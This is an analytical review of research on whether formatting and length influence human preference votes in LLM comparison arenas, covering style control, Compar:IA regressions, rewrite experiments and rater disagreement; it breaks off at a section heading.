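Style control gives length and formatting the same weight on every prompt, but people may care more about presentation when they ask for a poem than when they ask for a sum. A simple argument predicts this:

1. Nobody can show that one good answer to a subjective prompt is right and another wrong.
2. Raters who can't choose by correctness fall back on presentation.
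3. Presentation should therefore influence votes more on subjective prompts than on objective ones.

The second step is the weakest. Correctness is only one part of substance, so raters who can't use it to choose between two responses can still pick the funnier story or the more practical advice. Raters face the same difficulty on many objective prompts. In most of the mathematics battles that Jung and colleagues examined, for example, both answers were correct.

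People may use presentation to judge correctness. On *Search Arena*, where models search the web, people tended to prefer answers with more citations. The coefficient for irrelevant citations (0.27) was almost as large as the one for citations that supported the answer's claims (0.29). These figures come from about 800 conversations of all kinds.

The third step could hold even if people like bold text equally on every prompt, because a difference in correctness would sometimes outweigh a difference in bold text, but this effect alone would be small. Suppose extra bold text raises an answer's odds of winning by 35% when the answers are otherwise equal. In Jung and colleagues' data, exactly one of the two answers was correct in 23% of battles, and the correct answer won 74% of those. If bold text is unrelated to correctness, a regression on such votes would still give an increase of about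 33%. A large gap between subjective and objective prompts would therefore mean that people give presentation more weight when there is no right answer.

Researchers can test for this by letting a feature's coefficient depend on the prompt. In the regression, the term for bold text becomes

(*g* + *h* × *s*) × *z*

Here *z* is the difference in bold text between the two answers, and *s* is 1 for subjective prompts and 0 for objective ones. The coefficient on *z* is *g* for objective prompts and *g* + *h* for subjective ones, so *h* should be positive if the argument is right. Both kinds of prompt should come from the same data, since a difference between two websites could be due to their visitors or their models.

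### Bold text in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues come close to this test with their French votes from Compar:IA. They counted the bold passages, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji in each answer and added the differences to a Bradley–Terry regression. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they counted only the text the voter had already seen. Their main analysis covers the 116 models with at least 100 battles, which leaves 137,113 votes.

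Across all prompts, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, or a 54% win rate in an otherwise even match. The increase in odds was 9.1% for headers, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emoji. Code blocks had no clear effect.

Zilinskas and colleagues then sorted the prompts into tasks and repeated the regression for each one.

| Task | Votes | Change in odds from bold text | Win rate in an even match | Rough 95% interval for the change in odds |
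|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9% | 58% | +14% to +69% |
| Summarising | 2,943 | +34.7% | 57% | +12% to +62% |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1% | 56% | +16% to +42% |
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% | 56% | +21% to +33% |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1% | 54% | +3% to +38% |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | 54% | −10% to +51% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1% | 54% | +5% to +26% |
| Lists and tables | 2,956 | +7.8% | 52% | −10% to +29% |
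| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | 47% | −28% to +8% |

The intervals in the last column are estimates, made by widening the interval for all prompts together (16.0% to 22.4%) to account for each task's smaller sample. Like the published results, they show a clear effect for every task except mathematics, lists and tables, and translation.

The order of the table doesn't match the simple argument, under which advice, ideas and writing should be at the top and code and mathematics at the bottom. Advice is at the top, but code is above both ideas and writing. The estimates for mathematics and writing are almost the same. Of the two, only the estimate for writing is distinguishable from zero, mainly because writing has more than eight times as many votes.

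Averaging the coefficients, weighted by votes, gives an increase of 18.9% for the three subjective tasks and 26.5% for code and mathematics. Counting translation as objective too lowers the second figure to 18.6%. The margin of error on the gap is roughly 14 percentage points in both cases, so bold text could matter equally for both kinds of prompt, or somewhat more for either.

The task labels are rough. Zilinskas and colleagues assigned them by looking for French keywords in the opening prompt, and put about a third of prompts under "other". They did not validate these rules on this data. A question about the total cost of a loan, for example, might contain none of the words that mark a mathematics prompt. Labelling mistakes like this would tend to make the tasks look more alike than they are.

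The units may also differ between tasks, because Zilinskas and colleagues don't say whether they calculated a standard deviation for each task or one for all of them. Suppose each extra bold passage adds 0.02 to the log-odds in both advice and mathematics, but the standard deviation is 16 passages for advice and 8 for mathematics. With separate standard deviations, bold text would appear to raise the odds by 38% for advice and 17% for mathematics, even though each passage affects voters equally in both tasks.

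### Other formatting, and the subject of the prompt

Code blocks raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 13.1% on coding prompts but lowered them by 6.1% on writing prompts. These effects nearly cancel out when averaged over all prompts. Code blocks make a program easier to read and copy, but they have no obvious use in a letter. They also raised the odds by 23.2% on translation prompts, perhaps because they separate the translated text from the model's comments.

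The results for emoji fit better with the idea that presentation counts more on subjective prompts. Emoji raised the odds of a response being preferred by 11.5% on writing prompts and had no clear effect on code or mathematics prompts, but they also had no clear effect on prompts for advice or ideas.

The nine tasks and five features give 45 estimates, and about two should appear to differ from zero by chance. Seventeen appear to, so formatting clearly matters on some tasks, but any single result could be due to chance.

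Grouping the votes by subject doesn't reveal a clearer pattern. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the regression to each of 14 subjects with at least 2,500 battles, and the estimate for bold text was positive in all of them. Bold text raised the odds of winning most for politics and government (63.7%) and law (43.9%), and least for business (16.9%) and education (15.0%). The arts (34.8%) were close to health (36.0%), and social issues (21.6%) were close to natural science and technology (20.9%).

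These subjects mix subjective and objective prompts. Politics, for example, includes questions about the date of an election and about whether the voting age should be lower. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since the intervals for the smaller subjects are wide and three of them include zero.

### Length and vocabulary

Longer answers tend to contain more bold text, and the regressions for each task don't control for length. Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for it in a regression on all prompts together, using the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. When they added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in the odds of winning associated with bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0%. Length raised the odds by 8.3%.

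Varied vocabulary had a larger effect, at 16.8%. The measure is the share of distinct words in each run of 50, so longer answers don't automatically score lower. It may capture substance as well as presentation, because answers with more specific information often use more varied words. Leaving out capitalised words, to remove most names, reduced the effect only to 13.3%.

No such joint estimates exist for separate tasks, so part of the 38.9% for advice could come from longer answers, which may contain more useful advice.

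Length also mattered much more when answers were short, raising the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. *Search Arena* found that length mattered less on factual lookups, even though factual questions usually get short answers. Its length coefficient was 0.156 for lookups and 0.334 for all votes, so an answer one standard deviation longer should win about 54% of votes on lookups and 58% overall.

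This is the best evidence for the simple argument, but it has two weaknesses. It compares lookups with all prompts, which include the lookups and other objective prompts. Also, an extra paragraph is of little use to someone who asks when a museum opens but may inform someone who asks for an analysis, so the gap may come partly from substance.

Fradkin and colleagues found that correctness and presentation only sometimes trade off on Arena, whereas the simple argument assumes that one gains influence as the other loses it. They gave each prompt three scores, none of which measures subjectivity. When the first score is high, the penalty for inaccuracy is smaller and length and tables help an answer more, which fits the argument. But when the third score is one standard deviation above average, the penalty for inaccuracy is about 15% larger than usual, and tables also help more. An answer with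 a table then beats an otherwise identical one without a table 59% of the time, compared with 54% on an average prompt.

### First replies and longer conversations

A different comparison on Compar:IA gives some support to the idea that people fall back on presentation. Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% when they voted after two or more. With length and language held equal, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effects of length and vocabulary were only slightly smaller after two or more exchanges, and those differences could be due to chance.

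Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible cues such as bold text may matter most when voters have little other evidence about the two models. After several exchanges, voters have also seen how each model responds to corrections and uses what they said earlier. The second step of the simple argument is similar, but there voters lack a right answer rather than evidence about the models.

The drop may have other explanations, because users choose whether to continue the conversation, and those who do may be more careful readers or have different tasks. The subject of the conversation doesn't seem to be the reason, since the drop stayed the same when Zilinskas and colleagues let the effects of formatting vary by subject.

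The counting method could also contribute. Zilinskas and colleagues counted bold passages across all of a model's replies up to the vote, so in a longer conversation the same total difference is spread over several replies and may be less noticeable. But they measured length the same way, and the effect of length hardly changed.

Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, which found that headings, highlighting and similar cues helped people learn. The benefit did not depend on how much people already knew about the subject. This finding neither confirms nor contradicts their suggestion, because prior knowledge of a subject is not the same as experience with two models.

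### Role-play and data analysis

Two specialised arenas are near opposite ends of the range from subjective to objective.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen models on role-play. The models continued social scenes, such as a meeting between two former colleagues whose careers have diverged, and annotators judged the results in pairs. The longer answer won only 51% of the time, but in Scale AI's chat application, much longer answers usually won.

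Wang and colleagues told the models to reply in one to three sentences, so replies could differ in length by at most two sentences. Their annotators were also trained, given written guidelines, and required to explain each choice with specific details from the answers. The result shows that people don't have to rely on length when there is no right answer. These annotators had plenty of substance to judge, and six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned the character's behaviour, such as whether it resolved a problem or repaired a relationship.

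*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied data analysis, where people can check many of the results. Users supplied a task and a dataset, then chose between complete reports from two models without knowing which model wrote which. The data contain 2,038 votes from 779 people on 12 models.

Sun and colleagues ran a regression on nine features, controlling for the models' strengths. A report with a lead of one standard deviation in number of figures had 68% higher odds of winning. For the same lead in other features, the odds were 59% higher for running time, 58% for tables and 24% for the number of files produced. Word and page counts had no clear effect after accounting for the other features, although the report with more words won 68% of the time in the raw votes.

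Figures and tables can contain results that the other report lacks, so they are not only presentation. The most common reasons users gave for choosing a report were that it was more complete (61% of votes with a stated reason), was more accurate (49%) and had better charts (32%).

A smaller comparison separates correctness from presentation more directly. Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges assess 500 pairs of reports. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those pairs (41%). With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, and the judges may have been wrong about which report was more correct. But the result provides no evidence that users ignore presentation when a task has checkable answers.

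In a direct comparison of the two arenas, presentation appears to matter more for data analysis than for role-play, the opposite of what we would expect from the simple argument. However, the arenas differ in the features measured and the kinds of raters. Sun and colleagues also describe their tasks as open-ended, because a dataset usually allows several valid analyses.

### The missing comparison on Arena

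Arena's votes would allow a better test, because Arena collects votes on mathematics, coding and creative writing under the same rules. Its account of style control gives coefficients for all prompts combined. Separate coefficients for the three categories are hard to find and may be unpublished.

Researchers could estimate presentation coefficients for each category from the 140k release. They would need to use the same standard deviations for every category and, ideally, add a score for accuracy. Even then, a larger coefficient for creative writing could reflect differences in who asks for stories rather than the task itself.

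The votes so far show that the effect of a feature such as a code block depends on the task. They do not show that presentation as a whole counts more on subjective prompts. Bold text is the feature with the most evidence, and its estimated effects are at least as large for code as for writing.

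## Whether presentation is a bias or part of quality

Bold text wins votes for answers about code as well as for advice, but a regression coefficient can't show whether it makes those answers better. Style control corrects a bias if bold text only makes an answer look careful, but it removes part of the answer's quality from the score if bold text helps people find what they need.

### The case for removing presentation

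In 2024, Arena used two imaginary models to argue for style control. Model A writes good code and accurate answers but is terse. Model B is weaker on substance but writes long, "flowery" answers with attractive formatting. If enough voters are swayed by the formatting, B will rank above A, and people who choose a model from the ranking will get worse answers.

People seem to trust longer text too easily. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations of three lengths for a language model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

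Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a model's help. When the model was right and explained its answer without citing sources, they got 78.2% of the questions right. When it was wrong and explained its answer, they got 17.2% right. Without explanations, they did worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong.

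Presentation is also easy to change. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. An LLM judge gave the concise answers a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the gap to 41.9% and 51.6%. The detailed answers may have been more informative, but the model was no more capable. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that if rankings influence how developers build models, arenas may reward conspicuous presentation.

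Termignon and colleagues think some Compar:IA users vote based on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers closely. Careful reading would limit how much presentation distorts their votes.

### The case for keeping it

A recipe with numbered steps is more useful than the same recipe in a single paragraph because it is easier to follow, even though the numbers add almost no information. In the meta-analysis of teaching materials that Zilinskas and colleagues cite, headings and similar cues helped people learn and reduced the mental effort they reported. Someone comparing two answers also has to find the main points, though they aren't studying for a test.

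People like formatting. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) showed raters answers to 92 Arena prompts in several formats, including markdown, a simple markup that produces headings, bold text and tables. Raters preferred markdown to plain text in 81.1% of comparisons and plain text in 1.1%. The researchers don't say whether the two versions used the same words, so part of this gap may come from differences in content.

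Length is easier to defend, because a ranking that removed its whole effect would give a model no credit for being thorough.

The experiments on explanations also used questions with right answers. A request for party ideas has no right answer, so someone who prefers the longer list hasn't made a comparable mistake.

### Three causal claims

Presentation could be linked to votes in three ways:

- It is a separate influence if it changes votes without helping the reader.
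- It is a sign of good substance if capable models tend to write tidy, detailed answers and voters respond only to the substance.
- It is a route by which an answer helps if it makes the substance easier to understand or use, and people vote for the answer for that reason.

Any of these could give bold text a positive coefficient in a regression that doesn't control for substance. They differ in what would happen if someone added bold text to an answer and changed nothing else.

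| Presentation is | Effect of adding it to an unchanged answer | What style control removes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate influence | More votes, no benefit to the reader | A bias |
| A sign of substance | No change in votes | Some of the credit for substance |
| A route | More votes, and the reader benefits | A real benefit |

More than one can be true at once. Headings may help readers of a long report and merely impress readers of a short one.

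Researchers also use different causal terms for presentation. Arena calls length a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison between models, but adds that what counts as one is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator". A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. In their account, a model affects the vote directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, and length control keeps only the direct effect. Calling the indirect effect undesirable is a judgement that can't be derived from the votes.

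### How style control can go wrong

LMSYS warns that showing the working can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose, for example, that voters care only about correctness and always recognise it. Suppose also that answers that show their working are right 80% of the time, and other answers 50% of the time. Model A always shows its working, and model B never does.

If models A and B make unrelated mistakes, only A is right on 40% of prompts and only B is right on 10%. On the remaining 50%, both are right or both are wrong, and voters split evenly. A wins 40% of the votes from the first group and 25% from the last, for a total of 65%, which corresponds to a lead of 108 rating points.

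Suppose other models show their working on some prompts and not on others, with the same effect on correctness. When only one of two such models shows its working, its longer answer also wins 65% of the time. The regression therefore gives this difference in length a coefficient of ln(65/35), or 0.62. A's advantage over B in log-odds is also 0.62, so the regression attributes all of it to length. After style control, A and B have equal scores, although A is right far more often and no voter cared about length.

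The tie is correct if A shortens its answers by no longer doing the working, since it would then be right only half the time and do no better than B. But if A did the working privately and showed only the result, its answers would be just as short and it would still win 65% of the votes. The regression doesn't distinguish between these two ways of shortening A's answers.

The result also depends on why the other models' answers differ in length. If half of those differences come from padding that voters ignore, the longer answer wins only 57.5% of the time, and A keeps a lead of about 55 points. The votes between A and B can't correct this because A's answers are always longer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same problem for AlpacaEval.

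*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found something similar when it compared three kinds of GPT-4 answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. The table shows their win rates against the usual reference answers and against reference answers of similar length.

| Kind of answer | People, usual references | LLM judge with length control | People, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
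| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Length control reduced the judge's clear preference for the quality-enhanced answers to a tie, yet people still preferred them over reference answers of similar length. The judge's preferences don't explain this difference, because without length control it gave these answers a 70.2% win rate, close to the rate for people. But people's preference was weaker when the lengths matched, so some of the original advantage was associated with length.

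One remedy is to measure correctness directly, as Fradkin and colleagues do, so that length no longer stands in for it. In the worked example, the length coefficient would then fall to zero. However, the accuracy term would explain A's whole lead, so the models' remaining scores would still be equal. A useful ranking would have to add each model's accuracy back in.

Developers could also exploit the adjustment by truncating the answers on which their model does badly. The regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large length coefficients to prevent this.

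In the worked example, length is a stand-in for correctness, which someone could check separately. When the prompt asks for a particular form, length is part of the substance and can't be separated from it. Suppose the prompt requests a haiku, and model A writes three lines while model B writes five stanzas. A wins because its answer is short. But the length coefficient comes mostly from other prompts, where longer answers do better, so style control treats A's win as unexpected and gives A extra credit. If the prompt requests a ballad of twenty verses, and A writes all twenty while B stops after four, style control gives A less credit for winning.

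### Compar:IA's rankings against outside benchmarks

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this on their French data by comparing the raw ranking with one adjusted for formatting alone and another adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large 2512 fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34. The changes in predicted votes were smaller than these moves suggest. For example, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th but changed the expected winner in only 5.3% of battles.

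The researchers then calculated rank correlations with seven benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The broadest comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Matching models | Raw ranking | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
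| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations, and the full adjustment lowered six. This looks like evidence that presentation carries information about capability, but the seven results aren't independent because the benchmarks share many of the same models.

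The samples are also small. To measure the uncertainty, Zilinskas and colleagues resampled the matching models with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the change in correlation each time. For the Epoch index, the correlation changed by −0.014 with the formatting adjustment (95% interval −0.079 to +0.054) and by −0.081 with the full adjustment (95% interval −0.199 to +0.005). The first result is compatible with a small change in either direction. The second suggests a loss of agreement, but its interval just includes zero.

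The Epoch comparison leaves out some of the models that style control moved furthest, including GPT-5.3, which rose from 47th to 1st on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, and Mistral Medium 2508, which fell from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible. But style control also left Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 4th place and moved the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, which is harder to believe.

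More data wouldn't settle whether formatting is a bias or part of quality, because either view could explain a rise or a fall in the correlation with benchmarks after style control. If formatting is pure bias, but newer models are more capable and also use more of it, then it wins votes for the models that do better on benchmarks, and removing its effect would lower the correlation. If formatting helps readers, style control could remove a real benefit and still raise the correlation, because a test of science questions doesn't measure that benefit.

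In a comparison with LMArena's human-vote rankings, however, the formatting adjustment slightly raised all four correlations, although the interval for every change included zero. The full adjustment lowered all four, and the interval excluded zero for LMArena's raw overall ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and say that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could distinguish between the two views.

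### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

Most experiments of this kind use a language model to rewrite an answer, but the rewriter tends to change more than it was asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews and a reward model. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

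RATE solves this by rewriting the answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites. Both rewrites of the film review had corrected spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Reber and colleagues used this method on several reward models and found much smaller effects of length than ordinary comparisons of long and short answers produce.

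The method assumes that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they affect the score separately from the feature under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so these changes wouldn't cancel out.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 short English questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write and rewrite the answers to make such pairs. Three people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, judged each pair.

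When the answers differed in length, the majority chose the longer one in only 33.7% of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 25% to 44%. Reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time. When the answers differed in structure, such as the use of lists, people chose the more structured one in about 90% of pairs, and reward models scored it higher equally often. People chose the answer with more technical jargon in only 20.9% of pairs.

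This reverses the pattern in LMSYS's regression, where length had by far the largest coefficient and lists had a small one. The simplest explanation is that longer answers on Arena usually contain more substance, whereas GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else. People would then like length mostly as a sign of substance, and dislike it when it adds nothing new. Structure can't be only a sign of substance, because people preferred it in rewrites meant to keep the substance the same.

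The two results aren't directly comparable, though. The change from prose to a list is probably larger than one standard deviation in the number of lists on Arena. Bharadwaj and colleagues also told their raters to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice, which may have made them notice structure more and like padding less.

The majority votes also don't show how often raters disagreed. All three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs, compared with 40 of the 95 structure pairs, according to the published agreement rates. In the paper's appendix, the instruction given for removing structure is actually one for GPT-4o to remove flattery. This is probably a printing error, since answers rewritten that way would have kept their structure.

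A smaller test found a much weaker preference for formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model write the same content as markdown and as plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. They agreed on only 53% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance. On the same pairs, four of five LLM judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased, but two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer. If the 60 choices were independent, the true rate could be from about 44% to 68%.

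Soumik also compared the judges' preferences across topics, with ten questions per topic. The score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, here averaged over the five judges.

| Topic | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Factual questions | +0.76 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | +0.71 |
| Coding | +0.57 |
| Following instructions | +0.56 |
| Creative writing | +0.06 |

When content was held roughly constant, formatting affected LLM judges' choices least on the most subjective topic. Nobody has published the same comparison with a large group of people. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case formatting would be part of those answers' quality and not a bias.

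### Padding an answer and cutting it short

Soumik tested length in two ways. In 50 pairs, a model padded a short answer with filler, which should not have improved it. In another 25, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that favors only length should prefer the longer answer in both tests, while one that favors substance should prefer it only in the second.

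| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when it adds filler | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognised the complete answers, but three also rewarded filler. The filler test is flawed, however, because the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the answer counted as longer was the one without the filler.

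### What a rewrite can isolate

Some changes to presentation leave the content alone, such as removing bold formatting without altering a word. But turning a list into prose may add content, because prose needs connecting words such as "because" and "however", which can express relations that the list left out.

Asking for a style can unintentionally change an answer's content. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compared answers in an expert style with versions whose instructions tried to limit that style's side effects. Each version contained points that the other lacked. The expert answers gave more background, while the others focused more on immediate requirements and next steps. A preference between them would therefore partly reflect differences in content.

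Even when two versions of an answer differ only in formatting, researchers who record only votes can't tell whether formatting sways readers independently of quality or helps them understand and use the answer. Both explanations predict that the formatted version will win. Researchers would also have to test whether its readers understand more, work faster or notice more errors. Zilinskas and colleagues propose adding or removing formatting at random and recording how long people spend reading. This would also test their suggestion that visible cues matter most after a single exchange.

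Measuring how well readers understand an answer and spot its errors is reasonable for a tax question but of little use for a poem. If line breaks make someone enjoy a poem more, the enjoyment is itself the benefit, and there may be no separate outcome to show that the reader was wrong to prefer it.

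## How far raters differ in taste

One reader may enjoy a poem's line breaks while another finds them distracting, and neither is wrong. But taste is only one of three reasons why people vote differently on the same two answers:

- **Error.** A rater overlooks a mistake, misreads an answer or clicks carelessly.
- **An unclear request.** Raters interpret the prompt differently, and each votes for the answer that fits their interpretation.
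- **Taste.** Raters understand the prompt and both answers but like different things, and would still like them next week.

Collecting more votes helps most with random errors. If everyone would prefer answer A on a careful reading, but each voter has a 20% chance of picking B by mistake, A might lose a vote among five people but will almost certainly win among a thousand. Even then, A will get only about 80% of the votes instead of all of them. Errors that voters share, such as believing the same plausible falsehood, don't cancel out.

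When a request is unclear, more votes show how common each interpretation is, but only the person who wrote the prompt knows which one they meant. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so unclear requests should cause less disagreement there than among hired raters.

With taste, more votes give a more precise average of people's preferences, but there may be nobody whose preferences match the average.

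### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose a user asks for party ideas, and voters compare a long list with a short one. Half of the voters like long lists and choose the long one 90% of the time. The other half like short lists and choose the long one only 10% of the time. The long list wins 50% of the votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both lists the same score, although every voter has a strong preference.

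The result would be the same if nobody cared about length and everyone chose at random. Comparing different people's votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because two randomly chosen voters would agree half the time in both. But if the same person voted twice, the votes would match 82% of the time in the divided crowd and 50% in the indifferent one.

A small lead can also hide strong tastes. If 60% of the voters liked long lists, the long answer would win 58% of the votes and lead by 56 rating points. The lead would mostly reflect how many voters were in each group.

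### How often people agree

Few studies have people judge the same answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, they judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

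If a rater always has an 80% chance of choosing the answer they usually prefer, two of their votes on the same pair of answers will match 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on about a third of such pairs, so disagreement of this size is not, by itself, evidence that tastes differ. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten people, some of whom may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

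People can agree even less when the criterion is subjective. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. But a language model's choice matched the majority's 72% of the time, so the raters must have shared some preferences.

To show that tastes differ more on subjective prompts than on objective ones, researchers would need to measure agreement on both under the same conditions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) comes close by comparing ordinary prompts with prompts personalised for a particular user. Human raters agreed on 94% of the ordinary prompts and 40% of the personalised ones. The sample was small, and the 40% figure has a reported spread of 43 percentage points either way. The personalised prompts also often had longer answers and more requirements, and raters had to judge the answers from the perspective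 of someone whose preferences they might not share. Some of the drop may therefore come from error rather than differences in taste.

A much larger dataset shows no difference in agreement between types of prompt, but the way it was filtered would hide one. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments on each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. However, the researchers had kept only the three judgments that agreed most on each pair, and had discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, partly because such tasks might be "overly subjective". This filtering would remove most of the disagreement that a comparison of subjective and objective prompts should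 measure.

### What hired raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept raters' disagreements when they studied two datasets made up mostly of open-ended requests from real users: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one answer and at least one other rater strongly preferred the other.

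The researchers read samples of these disagreements and labelled the likely causes. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
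| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The first row covers prompts such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one answer, the model described itself as a database server, while in the other it displayed a command line and waited for input.

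Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. It shows how the answers differed, but the same rater might have chosen the other answer on another day, as often happened in the repeated test. Subtle errors are also easy to miss, so some disagreements attributed to length may have arisen because only one rater noticed an error. The published frequencies don't separate subjective prompts from objective ones.

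Jiang and colleagues collected data better suited to measuring how widely preferences vary. They asked 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of answers, ten pairs for each of 50 prompts. With 25 votes per pair, it is easy to tell a 13–12 split from a 24–1 split, which is impossible with three votes. But all the prompts are open-ended, so these data can't show whether people agree more on objective prompts.

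### The reasons behind subjective votes

Arena's voters rarely judge the same pair of answers, so Jia and colleagues looked for disagreement in the likely reasons behind people's votes. Voters picked a winner in 78.8% of the subjective votes studied, although both answers were usually acceptable.

They showed GPT-4o each prompt and both answers, but not the vote, and asked it why somemight prefer either answer. This produced 95,511 different criteria. About half concerned content, a quarter style and an eighth structure. They then used the votes to divide the criteria into those that favoured the chosen answer and those that favoured the rejected one.

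If voters wanted the same things, the two sets of criteria should differ. Jia and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the criteria into two clusters by meaning, then compared the clusters with the two sets. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.001. The same criteria appeared in both sets because some people had chosen detailed answers and others concise ones.

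Jia and colleagues take this to mean that people have no unified preferences on subjective prompts, but the test would miss even a fairly strong shared preference. If voters chose the more detailed answer 60% of the time, and the algorithm separated every criterion about detail from every criterion about concision, the index would still be only 0.04. In practice the algorithm may have split the criteria some other way, such as by subject matter. Voters must share some preferences, since reward models given no information about the voters picked the winner in 59% to 69% of test cases.

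Opposite tastes can lead to very different rankings of language models. Jia and colleagues trained a model to judge answers by a stated criterion and used it to rank language models on 522 subjective prompts. The ranking for people who like long answers was nearly the reverse of the ranking for people who like short ones (rank correlation −0.83).

### A short list of shared preferences

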